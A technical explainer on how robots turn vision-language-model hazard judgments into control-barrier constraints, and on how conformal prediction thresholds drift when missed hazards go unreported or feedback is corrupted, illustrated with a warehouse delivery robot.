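# Recalibrating a robot's uncertainty about hazards in deployment, when nobody tells it which judgments were wrong

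## How a robot turns a model's hazard judgments into constraints, and how the threshold is set

Contextual safety is the part of robot safety that depends on what the things in a scene mean. A delivery robot that steers around a wet-floor sign can still drive onto the wet tiles next to it. A row of traffic cones closes an aisle even if the gaps are wide enough to drive through. Older safety systems handle such cases only if an engineer who knows the building has written the rule in advance. Some recent systems instead use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and produces text. The VLM names the hazards in the camera image, and software turns each one into a constraint, a rule the robot must follow, such as staying out of the area around the sign.

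The VLM's errors can lead the robot to impose no constraint for a real hazard (a miss) or to impose one where there is no hazard (a spurious constraint). Misses can hurt people, and spurious constraints can stop the robot from doing its work, so the operator needs a threshold for how sure the model must be that there is no hazard before the robot drops a constraint. Statistical methods can set this threshold from cases with known answers and keep adjusting it while the robot works. The adjustment requires knowing which judgments were wrong, but a robot in service seldom finds out that it missed a hazard.

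### From the camera image to the steering command

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system that needs neither a map nor a list of safety rules. In one simulated hospital scene, the ordinary controller tries to drive the robot into an area marked by a wet-floor sign.

The camera image goes to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, with a prompt that defines four spatial operators. ON picks out a surface, NEAR a solid object, AROUND the area around a person or something dangerous, and BETWEEN the gaps in a row of objects that blocks the way. The model writes a short justification, then a list of predicates that each apply an operator to a class of thing. If the image shows a wet floor sign, the model should list AROUND(wet_floor_sign) as unsafe and ON(floor) as safe.

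A segmentation model, SAM3, finds the sign's pixels, and the software enlarges that patch to include some of the surrounding floor. The depth camera gives each pixel a position in space, and the software assigns the resulting points to a floor grid with cells 20 cm wide. It counts the safe and unsafe points in each cell and adds the cell to the safe area if at least half of its points were safe.

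The last stage is a safety filter, a controller that alters the robot's planned action as little as possible so that the constraints hold. CORE's filter uses a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe area, zero on its edge and negative outside. In CORE, h is the distance to the edge, with a minus sign outside. At each control step the filter looks for the command closest to the planned one that satisfies

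dh/dt ≥ −κ(h)

where κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. CORE takes κ(h) = 0.25h. Two metres from the edge, the robot may close in at up to 0.5 metres per second; at 40 cm it may do 0.1, and on the edge it may not advance at all. A robot that starts inside the safe area therefore stays inside it.

This works well when the predicates are right. In 30 simulated trials where the planned route led into a hazard, CORE kept the robot out in 28. A version that generated its rules before observing the site did so in 5, and a filter that accounted only for solid obstacles did so in none. On a Boston Dynamics Spot robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, half of which had safe routes that it was supposed to leave unchanged.

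All of this assumes, as Ravichandran and colleagues state, that perception identifies an unsafe region before the robot enters it. If the VLM leaves out the sign, the wet tiles count as safe floor, h stays positive, and the filter allows the robot onto them. This happened in one of the five trials with the wet-floor sign. The sign was visible in the image, but the model listed the trash can and the table as obstacles and then wrote that "AROUND is not needed as there are no hazards or social entities."

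Other designs rely on a source outside the model to identify possible hazards. In *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025), a person states the rules in ordinary language and a language model translates them into constraints, so a hazard that nobody mentions gets no constraint. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM to predict how objects such as a loose ceiling fixture will move, but the list of objects comes from outside the model, and the paper treats detecting unlisted hazards as out of scope.

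CORE accounts for misses using the model's average accuracy. Gemma 3 27B got 85% of the unsafe predicates right on 100 images from the test scenes, and CORE takes 75% as a cautious lower bound. The model is small enough for hardware that a robot might carry, and a larger one would presumably do better. At the speed and VLM response time CORE assumes, the robot gets three looks at a hazard over a four-metre approach. From this, CORE derives a guarantee that 90% of journeys are safe.

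The weak point is that the looks are correlated. Three independent looks, each with a 25% chance of failure, would all fail about 1.6% of the time. But if the model misses a sign in one frame, perhaps because a trolley half hides it, the model will probably miss it in the next frame too. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee falls to 75% if the model fails across whole contexts rather than in isolated frames. They also list CORE's lack of an uncertainty estimate for each image as a limitation.

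### A score for each hazard

A threshold supplies part of what is missing, though it is an addition to CORE and not something its authors built. Suppose the VLM returns, for each candidate hazard, a probability p that the hazard is real. A designer might get it from the probability that the model assigns to the answer "yes". The nonconformity score, a number that is high when the true answer looked unlikely to the model, is then

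s = 1 − p

for a real hazard, and the robot imposes the constraint whenever s ≤ q. The threshold q is the largest score still covered. Take a patch of floor to which the model gives a 30% chance of being dangerously wet, so that s = 0.70. With q = 0.60 the robot drives across it, and with q = 0.80 it goes around. Raising q makes the robot impose more constraints, real and spurious alike.

The model assigns no probability to hazards it does not list as candidates. Kim and colleagues assign an infinite score when a required prediction is missing, and the natural equivalent here is the maximum, s = 1. Only q = 1 or higher covers such a hazard, and at that setting the robot treats every place as dangerous and stands still. A threshold can therefore recover hazards that the model rated as unlikely, but it is nearly useless for hazards that the model left out.

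### Setting the threshold before deployment

Split conformal prediction is the standard way to choose q from data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the general method. To apply it to hazards, the operator collects n real hazards that the model has not trained on, computes the score of each, and sorts the scores in increasing order. The operator then sets q to the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the target miss rate, the share of hazards the operator is willing to miss. With 99 hazards and α = 5%, q is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.82, the robot imposes a constraint whenever the model gives a hazard a probability of at least 18%.

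If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, then the new hazard's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). In 95 of those places the score is no larger than q, so the robot imposes the constraint with probability 95%. The miss rate meets the target however good or bad the VLM is, but a poor VLM gives real hazards high scores, which raises q and makes the robot stop for almost everything.

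The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets and possible new hazards, so it isn't guaranteed in a particular corridor or with the particular 99 calibration cases the operator collected. Kim and colleagues give the same warning about their own guarantee. Exchangeability also fails easily, for example when a robot calibrated in one building moves to another, the cleaning contractor changes its signs, or winter light makes puddles harder to see. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) point out in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* that even successive moments of a single journey are not exchangeable.

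### Moving the threshold during deployment

Online conformal prediction drops the assumption and corrects the threshold as errors come in. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the idea in a form that adjusts the nominal error level and then looks up the matching quantile. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, studied a more direct version, quantile tracking, which moves the threshold itself, and showed that the earlier method is a special case of it. Let err(t) be 1 if the robot missed the t-th hazard and 0 if it imposed the constraint. The update is

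q(t+1) = q(t) + γ (err(t) − α)

where γ is a step size. After a miss, q rises by γ(1 − α). After a hit, it falls by γα. At α = 5% one miss moves the threshold as far as 19 hits move it back, so q holds still on balance only if the robot misses one hazard in 20.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. The intermediate values of q cancel, which leaves

q(T+1) − q(1) = γ × (number of misses − αT)

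and dividing by γT gives

average error − α = (q(T+1) − q(1)) / (γT).

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows, provided that q cannot run away, and it can't. Let all scores lie between 0 and B (here B = 1). Once q exceeds B, the robot covers every hazard, err is 0 and q comes down. Once q drops below 0, the robot imposes no constraints, every hazard is a miss and q goes up. Since no single step is longer than γ, the threshold stays within an interval of length B + γ. Hence, if q starts between 0 and B,

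|average error − α| ≤ (B + γ) / (γT).

This argument doesn't use probability, so the average error tends to α whatever order the hazards come in, even if the building changes overnight or an adversary chooses the scenes.

The guarantee covers only the average. A robot could satisfy it by imposing constraints everywhere for 19 hazards and nowhere for the twentieth. Angelopoulos and colleagues state a theorem in their textbook that, with a fixed step size, the chance of covering the next case comes close to 0 and close to 1 infinitely often, even when the data are independent and their distribution never changes. Steps that shrink at a suitable rate let the threshold settle if the distribution of scores settles, but they also make it slower to react when the site changes. Choosing a fixed step size γ involves a similar compromise. In their 2023 experiments, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani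 mostly set γ to a tenth of the largest recent score, and warned that very high values make the prediction sets volatile while very low ones may not keep up with change.

Deployment breaks the other condition, which is that the derivation uses the true err(t) at every step. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026) note in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* that this requirement is often left implicit. Some robot systems can nearly meet it. Huriot and colleagues use adaptive conformal inference in a safety filter that predicts how safe an action is, then computes the value again one step later from the new observation. The gap between the two values serves as the error signal. But both values come from the same learned safety model, so the gap measures the model's consistency with itself and only indirectly its agreement with the world. When the VLM fails to name a hazard, the robot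 usually lacks even this indirect signal. If it crosses the wet tiles without slipping, it records the trip as uneventful.

### Errors over all scenes and misses over hazards

So far t has counted real hazards. Counting all scenes instead would be a serious mistake when hazards are rare. If 3% of scenes contain a hazard, a robot that misses every hazard is wrong in only 3% of scenes, which meets a 5% error target. Basic conformal methods nevertheless average over all scenes, and scenes are easier to count because the robot knows how many images it has processed.

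*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) gives an identity for the effect. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set of answers the method allows contains the true one. When overall coverage is at its target, the rare class's shortfall from that target equals the common class's surplus over it multiplied by the ratio of common to rare cases. With 97 harmless scenes to every 3 hazardous ones, that ratio is about 32. Overall coverage can then stay at a 95% target even if coverage of hazards falls to zero, as long as coverage of harmless scenes rises to just under 98%.

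The effect is large in real data, and the overall coverage figure would not have revealed it in any of the following cases. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov tested it on predicting drug properties. In one dataset, where 8% of the compounds were toxic, standard calibration with a 90% target covered the toxic class 4.2% of the time. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested 15 datasets, including card fraud and truck breakdowns, and found coverage of the rare class below 1% in the most imbalanced ones. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports the same pattern in skin images, with harmless moles over-covered and melanoma under-covered.

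The remedy is to calibrate each class separately, which for a robot means computing q from the scores of real hazards alone. When a hazard is real, the robot is then guaranteed to impose a constraint with probability at least 1 − α. Singh and colleagues measured an average gain of 61.7 percentage points in rare-class coverage from calibrating each class separately. On the toxicity data, coverage of the rare class rose to 94.6%, but the average number of labels that the method could not rule out also rose, from 0.99 to 1.75 out of two. In a robot, that indecision would produce constraints for hazards that aren't real. The calibration set also has to contain enough real hazards, however many harmless scenes it holds.

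The online update needs the same care, and the failure there is worse. If a robot applies the update after every scene but counts an error only when it misses a hazard, err averages 3% even if the robot misses every hazard. That is below α, so q keeps falling by an average of 0.02γ per scene. The argument that q must recover once it drops below zero no longer holds, because a harmless scene can't produce a miss. The update would gradually switch off the robot's constraints while the average error stayed below its target.

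### A warehouse as the running example

A delivery robot in a warehouse might judge 100 real hazards a day, such as spills, working forklifts and aisles closed off with cones. The operator has set α = 5%, so five misses a day are acceptable. With γ = 0.01, each miss raises the threshold q by 0.0095 and each hit lowers it by 0.0005, so five misses and 95 hits leave q unchanged. If the site switches to an unfamiliar kind of warning sign and misses rise to 12 in a day, q ends the day 0.07 higher, and the robot starts to impose constraints on weaker evidence.

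With B = 1, the bound puts the average miss rate within 3.4 percentage points of the target after 30 days, and within 0.3 points after a year. A step size of 0.1 would tighten the 30-day bound to about 0.4 points. But with a step that large, a single miss would raise q from, say, 0.80 to 0.895, and the robot would then stop at roughly a 10% chance of a hazard instead of 20%.

The figure of 100 real hazards is a simplification, because the robot cannot determine the true number. Its log contains the constraints it imposed, some of them spurious, but not the hazards it missed. An operator who finds 95 constraints in Tuesday's log cannot tell whether the warehouse had 80, 100 or 130 real hazards that day.

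## What a deployed robot finds out after it misjudges a hazard

Gaps in the log matter little when the robot can observe the truth later, as it can for some predictions. A robot that predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds can wait two seconds and look. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, used such delayed observations to update a threshold. At each step, their algorithm uses the distance between an agent's current position and the position predicted some steps earlier as the nonconformity score. They tested it on a drone avoiding a flying frisbee. Two recent systems for driving through crowds, *CoCoNav* (2026) and *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026), recalibrate from the same kind of error.

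The robot can check all of these predictions, good and bad, with sensors it already carries, but hazard judgments are harder to check. If the robot decides that a patch of floor is dry enough to cross, the next camera frames usually don't show whether it was right. If it goes around, it never finds out what would have happened if it had crossed.

### What the robot can observe in each case

| | The hazard is real | There is no hazard |
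|---|---|---|
| **Robot imposes a constraint** | Hit: the robot stays away and nothing happens. | Spurious constraint: the robot stays away and nothing happens. The delivery is late or fails, and people may complain. |
| **Robot imposes no constraint** | Miss: the robot goes through, usually without harm. Occasionally it slips, hits something or has to be stopped. | Correct: the robot goes through and nothing happens. |

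The log records whether the robot judged something to be a hazard, but calibration also requires knowing whether it was one. For either judgment, the robot's sensor readings look much the same whether the judgment was right or wrong.

Suppose 1% of the patches the robot crosses are dangerously wet, and a wet patch makes it slip one time in 20. After a crossing without a slip, the chance that the patch was wet is still 0.95%, so the crossing is almost no evidence that the robot's judgment was right. In the warehouse with five misses a day, the same slip rate would produce one slip every four days, and the other 19 misses would look like ordinary crossings.

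Spurious constraints are easier to notice because they block work. Staff see the robot waiting in front of a dry aisle and complain. But a complaint doesn't prove that the constraint was spurious, because a correct constraint can delay a delivery just as long, and the person waiting for the parcel may not know there was a spill.

A correct constraint also prevents the event that would have confirmed it, since a robot that keeps off the wet tiles can't slip on them. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses the general problem as intervention effects, where a decision influences the outcome and only the outcome under that decision can be observed.

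### Selective labels

Researchers who study lending, hiring and bail call a closely related problem selective labels. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains that a lender sees whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Similarly, a robot that imposes a constraint sees no outcome. The robot is worse off than the lender because it gets a clear answer from crossing the floor only if something goes wrong, while a lender that grants a loan eventually sees either repayment or default.

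The robot's problem is in one respect simpler than that of analyzing a judge's decisions, because the robot's decision depends only on the score and the threshold, and software can log both. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a judge may act on information missing from the file, so two defendants with identical files can still differ in ways that affected the decision.

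But with a fixed threshold, the robot goes around every place with a score at or below q, so it has no crossings at those scores to learn from. The paper's exact estimates require overlap, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of revealing its outcome, and a fixed threshold rules that out.

### Hazards that leave a physical trace

Some hazards leave evidence in the robot's own sensors, which off-road robots have used for years to learn which ground they can drive on. *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation* (2023) describes several earlier systems. One treated ground it had driven over as safe and used a bumper to mark obstacles. Others used the sound of the wheels on different surfaces, or wheel odometry and inertial sensors. One of these systems collected its data and learned a model in 25 minutes.

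*FLINT* (2026) compared models on a Clearpath Husky driving through forest and gravel, keeping the route, day and planner fixed. The best models trained on the robot's own experience needed fewer human interventions than a model trained on human labels.

The labels have two weaknesses that matter for hazards. They cover a single class, the ground the robot has already crossed, as *Learning Off-Road Terrain Traversability with Self-Supervisions Only* (2023) notes. Methods that learn from one class plus unlabelled data remain sensitive to biased data and rare obstacles, according to *SyNeT* (2026). The labels also depend on the robot that collected them. In an example from the *FLINT* paper, a robot heavy enough to crush a bush labels it as traversable, although a smaller robot would get stuck.

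The same procedure could be harmful for contextual hazards. A robot that crosses wet tiles without slipping would label them safe, and training on that label would reinforce its failure to recognize the hazard.

Many contextual hazards leave no trace unless they cause harm. If a robot carries a glass of water over an open laptop and spills nothing, its sensors record no harm, just as they would over an empty desk. The same is true if it drives through a coned-off aisle while the workers are at lunch. The constraints against these actions were still right, because they concern the risk and not the result of one trip. Even a perfect record of events would not show whether such a constraint should have applied, so a person or some other judge would have to decide.

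### How much feedback the statistical methods assume

Methods for online conformal prediction differ in the feedback they require after each judgment. The table runs from most information to least, but only roughly, because intermittent feedback can give either the full answer or just whether the judgment was a hit or a miss.

| Feedback model | What the method receives | What this would take on a robot |
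|---|---|---|
| Full | The true answer every time | Someone inspects every place the robot judged |
| Intermittent | The answer, or hit or miss, on some occasions | Someone inspects places chosen with a known probability |
| Semi-bandit | Hit or miss every time, and the true answer after a hit | Someone reports every miss and confirms every real hazard that the robot avoided |
| Bandit | Hit or miss every time | Someone marks every judgment on a real hazard as a hit or a miss |
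| None | Nothing about the answers the robot acted on | Someone supplies labels for other cases |

The word "bandit" comes from slot machines, where a player sees only the payout of the machine they chose. Some papers use "bandit feedback" to mean that a method proposes a single label and the feedback shows whether it was correct. The table instead follows the usage in *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026), where the method chooses a set and the feedback shows only whether the set succeeded.

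The warehouse robot can do without the true answer because its update needs only err(t). Bandit feedback is therefore enough for its long-run guarantee. Gollapudi and colleagues use the same kind of update and concentrate on keeping the cost of the chosen sets low. They warn against clipping the control variable to its allowed range, because clipping erases errors that the method has not yet made up for, and the sum behind the guarantee no longer cancels. Their algorithm instead lets the variable overshoot slightly and then chooses everything or nothing until it comes back. On a robot, choosing everything would mean standing still, and choosing nothing would mean ignoring every hazard, which is hard to defend when the hazards can hurt someone.

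Methods for intermittent feedback don't need a result every time. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) gives each round a probability p that the result is observed, which may depend on the current input and on the past. When a result arrives, the method divides the usual step by p, as *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) explains, so with p = 0.1 each observed result moves the threshold ten times as far. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) also keeps the long-run guarantee when results are missing, and it uses prior knowledge about the scores.

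The correction works because p is the same for hits and misses in the same situation, which isn't true of reports from a deployed robot. People report a miss that causes a slip but not one that has no consequences, and they rarely report that the robot correctly avoided a puddle. If the software counts unreported judgments as hits, the threshold ends up too low. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, listed at the bottom of the table, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) request labels separately instead of using any reports about deployed answers.

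### Semi-bandit methods and whether they fit a robot

Semi-bandit feedback looks like the closest match, since it was designed for cases where the true answer is visible only if the method included it. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) uses document search as its main example. A user asks a question and the system returns a set of passages. If the right passage is in the set, the user picks it, and if not, the user says so.

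In terms of the threshold q, the algorithm starts at the maximum, where the set contains everything. After a hit, it records the score of the true answer. After a miss, that score is unknown but must be above q, so the algorithm records q instead. This substitution is harmless as long as q is still above its ideal value, because the algorithm only uses the number of scores above the ideal threshold, not how far above it they are. After t of T rounds, it estimates the miss rate for each lower threshold, adds a safety margin of √(ln T / t), and lowers q to the smallest value that keeps the total within α. It never raises q.

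If the cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, q stays at or above its ideal value throughout with probability at least 1 − 2/T. Ge and colleagues tested the method on image classification, document search and auction prices, with 10,000 rounds and a 90% coverage target. It met the target in all three, but adaptive conformal inference did not, because in this setting it could update its estimate of the score distribution only with answers it had covered. Without the missing high scores, the threshold looked safer than it was, which led to more misses and more missing scores. A simpler method that used only the hit-or-miss result also reached the target, but more slowly.

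The safety margin would be a serious obstacle in the warehouse. With T = 10,000 and α = 5%, it doesn't fall to 5% until about round 3,700, and until then the algorithm has to keep q at its maximum, which leaves the robot standing still. That would last 37 days at 100 hazards a day, and longer in practice because a stationary robot would meet fewer hazards. The rule against raising q is also a poor fit for a site where the signs or lighting may change.

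*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. In each round, its algorithm draws a threshold at random from a grid, favouring values that have done well. The loss counts misses and adds a small penalty for large sets. After a hit, the true score is known, so the algorithm can work out how every threshold on the grid would have done. After a miss, it can still infer that every stricter threshold, which gives a smaller set, would have missed too. The long-run miss rate exceeds α by at most the average regret (the loss relative to the best fixed threshold) plus a term that vanishes over time. In the paper's experiments, the method did about as well as one with full feedback. On a robot, however, random draws would sometimes select a threshold so low that the robot drives into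 places it would normally avoid.

Both methods assume that somebody reports every miss. A person searching for a document notices when it is absent, but nobody in the warehouse is waiting for the robot to identify a particular puddle. The robot can't confirm its correct judgments either, because going around a suspected puddle doesn't reveal whether it was real. The methods could suit a robot if a remote operator checked every judgment, reviewing a list of possible hazards at each stop and either picking the real one or saying that it is missing.

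### How the threshold changes the data

Even honest reports would depend on the threshold in force when people made them. At q = 0.80, complaints about spurious constraints can only come from places where the model gives a hazard at least a 20% chance, and reports of missed hazards can only come from places it rated below 20%. If slips become rarer after the operator raises q, the VLM may have improved, or the robot may be going to fewer places where it could slip.

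Learning only from visible outcomes can make a robot's errors permanent. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of allowed models permits. Their example can be read as a lending problem in which every applicant would repay, but the lender's model accepts only the 10% who have a certain feature. Every loan made is repaid, so retraining makes the model more confident in the feature, and it keeps rejecting the other 90%. Similarly, a robot that avoids all shiny floors would never collect evidence that most of them are dry.

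The proposed remedy is to assume the worst about unseen cases, within known limits on how likely each outcome is. In a lending simulation, this came close to training with every label. The result depends on how many cases are unseen and how tight the limits are. For a kind of floor the robot has never crossed, the limits may be as wide as 0 to 100%.

The example holds even if nobody reacts to the model, but in practice people do react. Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes what it predicts. Dixit and colleagues mention that a pedestrian may stop if a robot comes too close. In a warehouse, staff who notice that the robot stops for every cone may start using cones to keep it out of their way, which would make a cone weaker evidence of a spill.

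*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a circular dependency between a car and a pedestrian. The safety distance affects how the car drives, which affects how the pedestrian walks, which in turn determines what safety distance is needed. The method starts with a distance known to be safe and collects data while the car uses it. Before adjusting the distance, it adds an allowance for how much the pedestrian's behavior could change in response, which requires knowing a bound on that change in advance.

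Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, apply a similar idea directly to thresholds. They start from a safe setting and relax it only if

estimated miss rate + sampling margin + τ × (size of the step) ≤ α

where τ is a cautious guess at how strongly the data respond to the threshold. Suppose q is 0.90, α is 5%, and data collected at the current setting suggest a 2% miss rate at 0.80, with a sampling margin of one percentage point. With τ = 0.2, a step of 0.10 adds two points, so the move to 0.80 is just allowed. If τ is large enough, every threshold along the way meets the target with high probability. Li and colleagues tested this on predicting credit defaults, not on robots.

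Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, measure how strongly the data respond to the predictor with a number L, which limits how much the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the predictor. They prove that for L ≥ 1 no method can guarantee coverage in every such environment without falling back on sets that contain every possible answer. For L below 1, the amount of data needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − L)². A warehouse that could otherwise calibrate on 100 hazards would need about 400 at L = 0.5 and about 10,000 at L = 0.9. These figures, like the method of Li and colleagues, assume that every case collected after each change to the predictor comes with its true label.

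## How missing and false error reports move the threshold

If a "report a problem" button feeds the threshold update, an engineer has to decide how the software treats judgments that nobody reports. The simplest rule counts them all as correct. Under that rule, the robot's actual miss rate can settle at several times the target while the logged rate matches the target exactly.

### Counting silence as success

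The reporting rate d is the share of true misses that produce an error report. The false-report rate f is the share of correct judgments that somebody reports as misses. This can happen when a worker stops the robot for an unrelated reason while it is going around a spill.

Let r(t) be 1 if a report arrives about the t-th hazard and 0 otherwise. The software has r(t) in place of the true err(t), so the update becomes

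q(t+1) = q(t) + γ (r(t) − α)

The earlier argument about adding up the updates still works, but it now applies to reports. As long as q stays within a bounded range, the share of hazards that draw a report tends to α. If the robot misses a share e of the hazards, reports come from a fraction d of those misses and a fraction f of the hits. The threshold therefore balances when

d e + f (1 − e) = α

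which gives

e = (α − f) / (d − f).

If staff report every miss and nothing else, d = 1, f = 0 and e equals α. If the warehouse staff report only one miss in five and make no false reports, d = 0.2, f = 0 and e = 0.05/0.2 = 25%. The robot then misses 25 of its 100 daily hazards, and staff report five of those misses. The five reports raise q by 0.0475 in total, and the 95 judgments that draw no report lower it by the same amount. The operator sees five reports a day, which equals the number of misses the target allows.

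A robot that starts out well calibrated, with q = 0.80 and five misses a day, gets one report on a typical first day, and q falls by 0.04. If every drop of 0.01 in q adds one miss a day, the miss rate reaches about 20% after a week, then rises slowly to 25% as q approaches 0.60. To the operator, the model seems to be doing better than its calibration data suggested.

The number of reports can reveal the problem only briefly, because the update keeps moving q until the number returns to five per 100 hazards. Suppose the staff get tired of reporting and d halves to 0.1. Reports drop to two or three a day, q falls in response, and reports return to five a day once the robot is missing 50 hazards a day. If a campaign raised d from 0.2 to 0.5, reports would rise to 12 or 13 a day and the campaign would look like a failure until q rose far enough to reduce misses to ten a day.

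The table gives the miss rate at which the threshold settles when the target is 5%.

| Share of misses reported (d) | No false reports | f = 1% | f = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 10% | 8.2% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 25% | 21% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 50% | 44% | 17% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A stable balance requires α to lie between f and d. If f = 0 and d is below α, even a robot that misses every hazard gets too few reports to stop the threshold from falling. At d = 4%, 100 misses produce four reports, and q still drops by 0.01 a day. Values of d this low could easily occur in practice. In the earlier example, a wet patch makes the robot slip one time in 20. If slips are the only source of reports, d is 5%, equal to the target, and the threshold balances only when the robot misses every hazard.

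At the other extreme, if f reaches α, correct judgments alone produce five reports per 100 hazards. The threshold then rises until the robot imposes constraints nearly everywhere.

In between, false reports partly make up for missing ones. With d = 20%, a false-report rate f of about 4.2% would bring the miss rate back to exactly 5%. An operator can't rely on this, because a rise in f from 4.2% to 5% would bring the robot to a standstill. If correct judgments were more likely than misses to be reported, the update would work backwards, because a lower threshold would produce fewer reports, and fewer reports would lower the threshold further.

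The calculation assumes that the software can count all 100 real hazards, which a robot can't do. In a more realistic version, the software counts each constraint without a complaint as a hit and each report as a miss, so it leaves out unreported misses. With d = 0.2, the miss rate then settles at 21%. If the robot also imposes 30 spurious constraints a day and counts those as hits, the miss rate is 27%, so the problem is about as bad either way.

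### Skipping the silent judgments

A more cautious engineer might update the threshold only when a report arrives. If people report only misses, every update then raises q by 0.0095. Starting from 0.80, q passes 1 after 22 reports, and the robot stands still.

Reports become rarer as q rises, but they don't stop, because the robot keeps missing hazards that the model never lists. Each time someone reports a missed hazard of this kind, the robot becomes more hesitant about everything else without getting better at noticing the next unlisted hazard.

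Both mistakes start when a log uses the same entry for "no error" and "no information". *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) avoids this by recording whether feedback arrived and, separately, what it was, so a missing result can't be mistaken for an observed zero. A robot's log needs the same extra field. The field doesn't show how many of the judgments without feedback were misses, but it keeps the software from counting that number as zero.

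### The theorem on corrupted feedback

In their 2026 paper on corrupted feedback, Wang and colleagues study the general case, in which the hit-or-miss signal can be wrong in any pattern. Let U be the number of unreported misses among T hazards and F the number of false reports. In this notation, an identity from their proof becomes

average error − α = (q(T+1) − q(1)) / (γT) + (U − F) / T.

The first term on the right is the same as with perfect feedback and vanishes over time if q stays bounded, but the second term remains. With 20 unreported misses per 100 hazards and no false reports, the miss rate ends up 20 percentage points above the target, which matches the balance equation.

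The theorem itself bounds the size of the gap:

|average error − α| ≤ (B + γ)/(γT) + |F − U|/T + max{αU, (1 − α)F}/T

Wang and colleagues describe the second term as the directional imbalance of the feedback errors. Equal numbers of unreported misses and false reports cancel. The third term covers drift, which is how far a run of wrong signals might carry q outside the range of possible scores. In the warehouse with d = 0.2, the imbalance term is 20 points and the drift term is one point, so the bound is nearly tight. A longer deployment or a different step size helps only with the first term.

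The bound does not distinguish between a robot that misses too much and one that stops too often. The paper's main example corresponds to the robot that stops too often. A neural network classifies 10,000 images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, and the method tries to keep the miss rate at 10%. Each hit-or-miss signal is wrong with probability c, whether the truth was a hit or a miss. As c rises, coverage climbs from 90% towards 100%, and the prediction sets grow until they contain almost every class.

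The balance equation explains why. Symmetric flips mean d = 1 − c and f = c, so

e = (α − c) / (1 − 2c).

If hits and misses were both misreported at a rate of c = 5%, the miss rate would settle at 5.6% instead of the target 10%. At c = 10%, it would fall to zero. At the target rate, hits outnumber misses nine to one, so misreporting both at the same rate creates nine false error reports for every miss it hides.

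A warehouse robot probably has more missing reports than false ones, the opposite of the CIFAR-100 example. Pressing a button takes effort, so false reports should be fairly rare, and most misses give nobody a reason to press it. Bad feedback could therefore also make a robot less cautious than it should be.

### Testing the two remedies on unreported misses

Wang and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, filtering, ignores the error signal when the threshold q alone shows whether the robot missed a hazard. If q is at or above the highest possible score, the robot covers every hazard, so any report of a miss must be false. If q is below zero, the robot covers none, so a miss has occurred even if none is reported. In both cases the algorithm applies the correct update. For values of q in between, it uses the signal as it is.

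Filtering removes the drift term from the bound. In the CIFAR-100 tests, it considerably reduced the excess coverage, though some remained. It doesn't help the warehouse robot that settles at q = 0.60, because 0.60 is well inside the range and the filter never acts. If d is below 5%, the filter stops q from falling further and further below zero. q then stays around 0, where the robot still misses nearly everything, although the threshold would recover sooner if people started to report more.

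The second remedy, active compensation, keeps the filter and also corrects the signals inside the range. For random flips with a known rate c, the correction amounts to replacing the report r with

(r − c) / (1 − 2c).

If flips are equally likely in both directions, this quantity equals the true error on average.

The algorithm estimates c in training rounds. It sets q to the maximum in a share 1 − α of these rounds, so that any error report is false, and to zero in the rest, so that any silence is an unreported miss. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, 50 training rounds were enough to keep coverage close to 90% over a wide range of flip rates.

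With one-sided under-reporting, however, this correction makes things worse. At d = 0.2 and f = 0, the 95% of training rounds with full constraints contain no wrong signals. In the remaining 5%, four signals in five are wrong. The pooled estimate is therefore c = 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. The formula then counts each silence as −0.043 of a miss, because it attributes some of the reports to false alarms and compensates for them. Each silence now lowers q by about 0.0009 instead of 0.0005. The new balance is at

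d e = α + c (1 − 2α) = 0.086

and the robot misses 43% of the hazards, up from 25% with no correction at all. The point at which the threshold collapses also moves, from d = 5% to about 9%.

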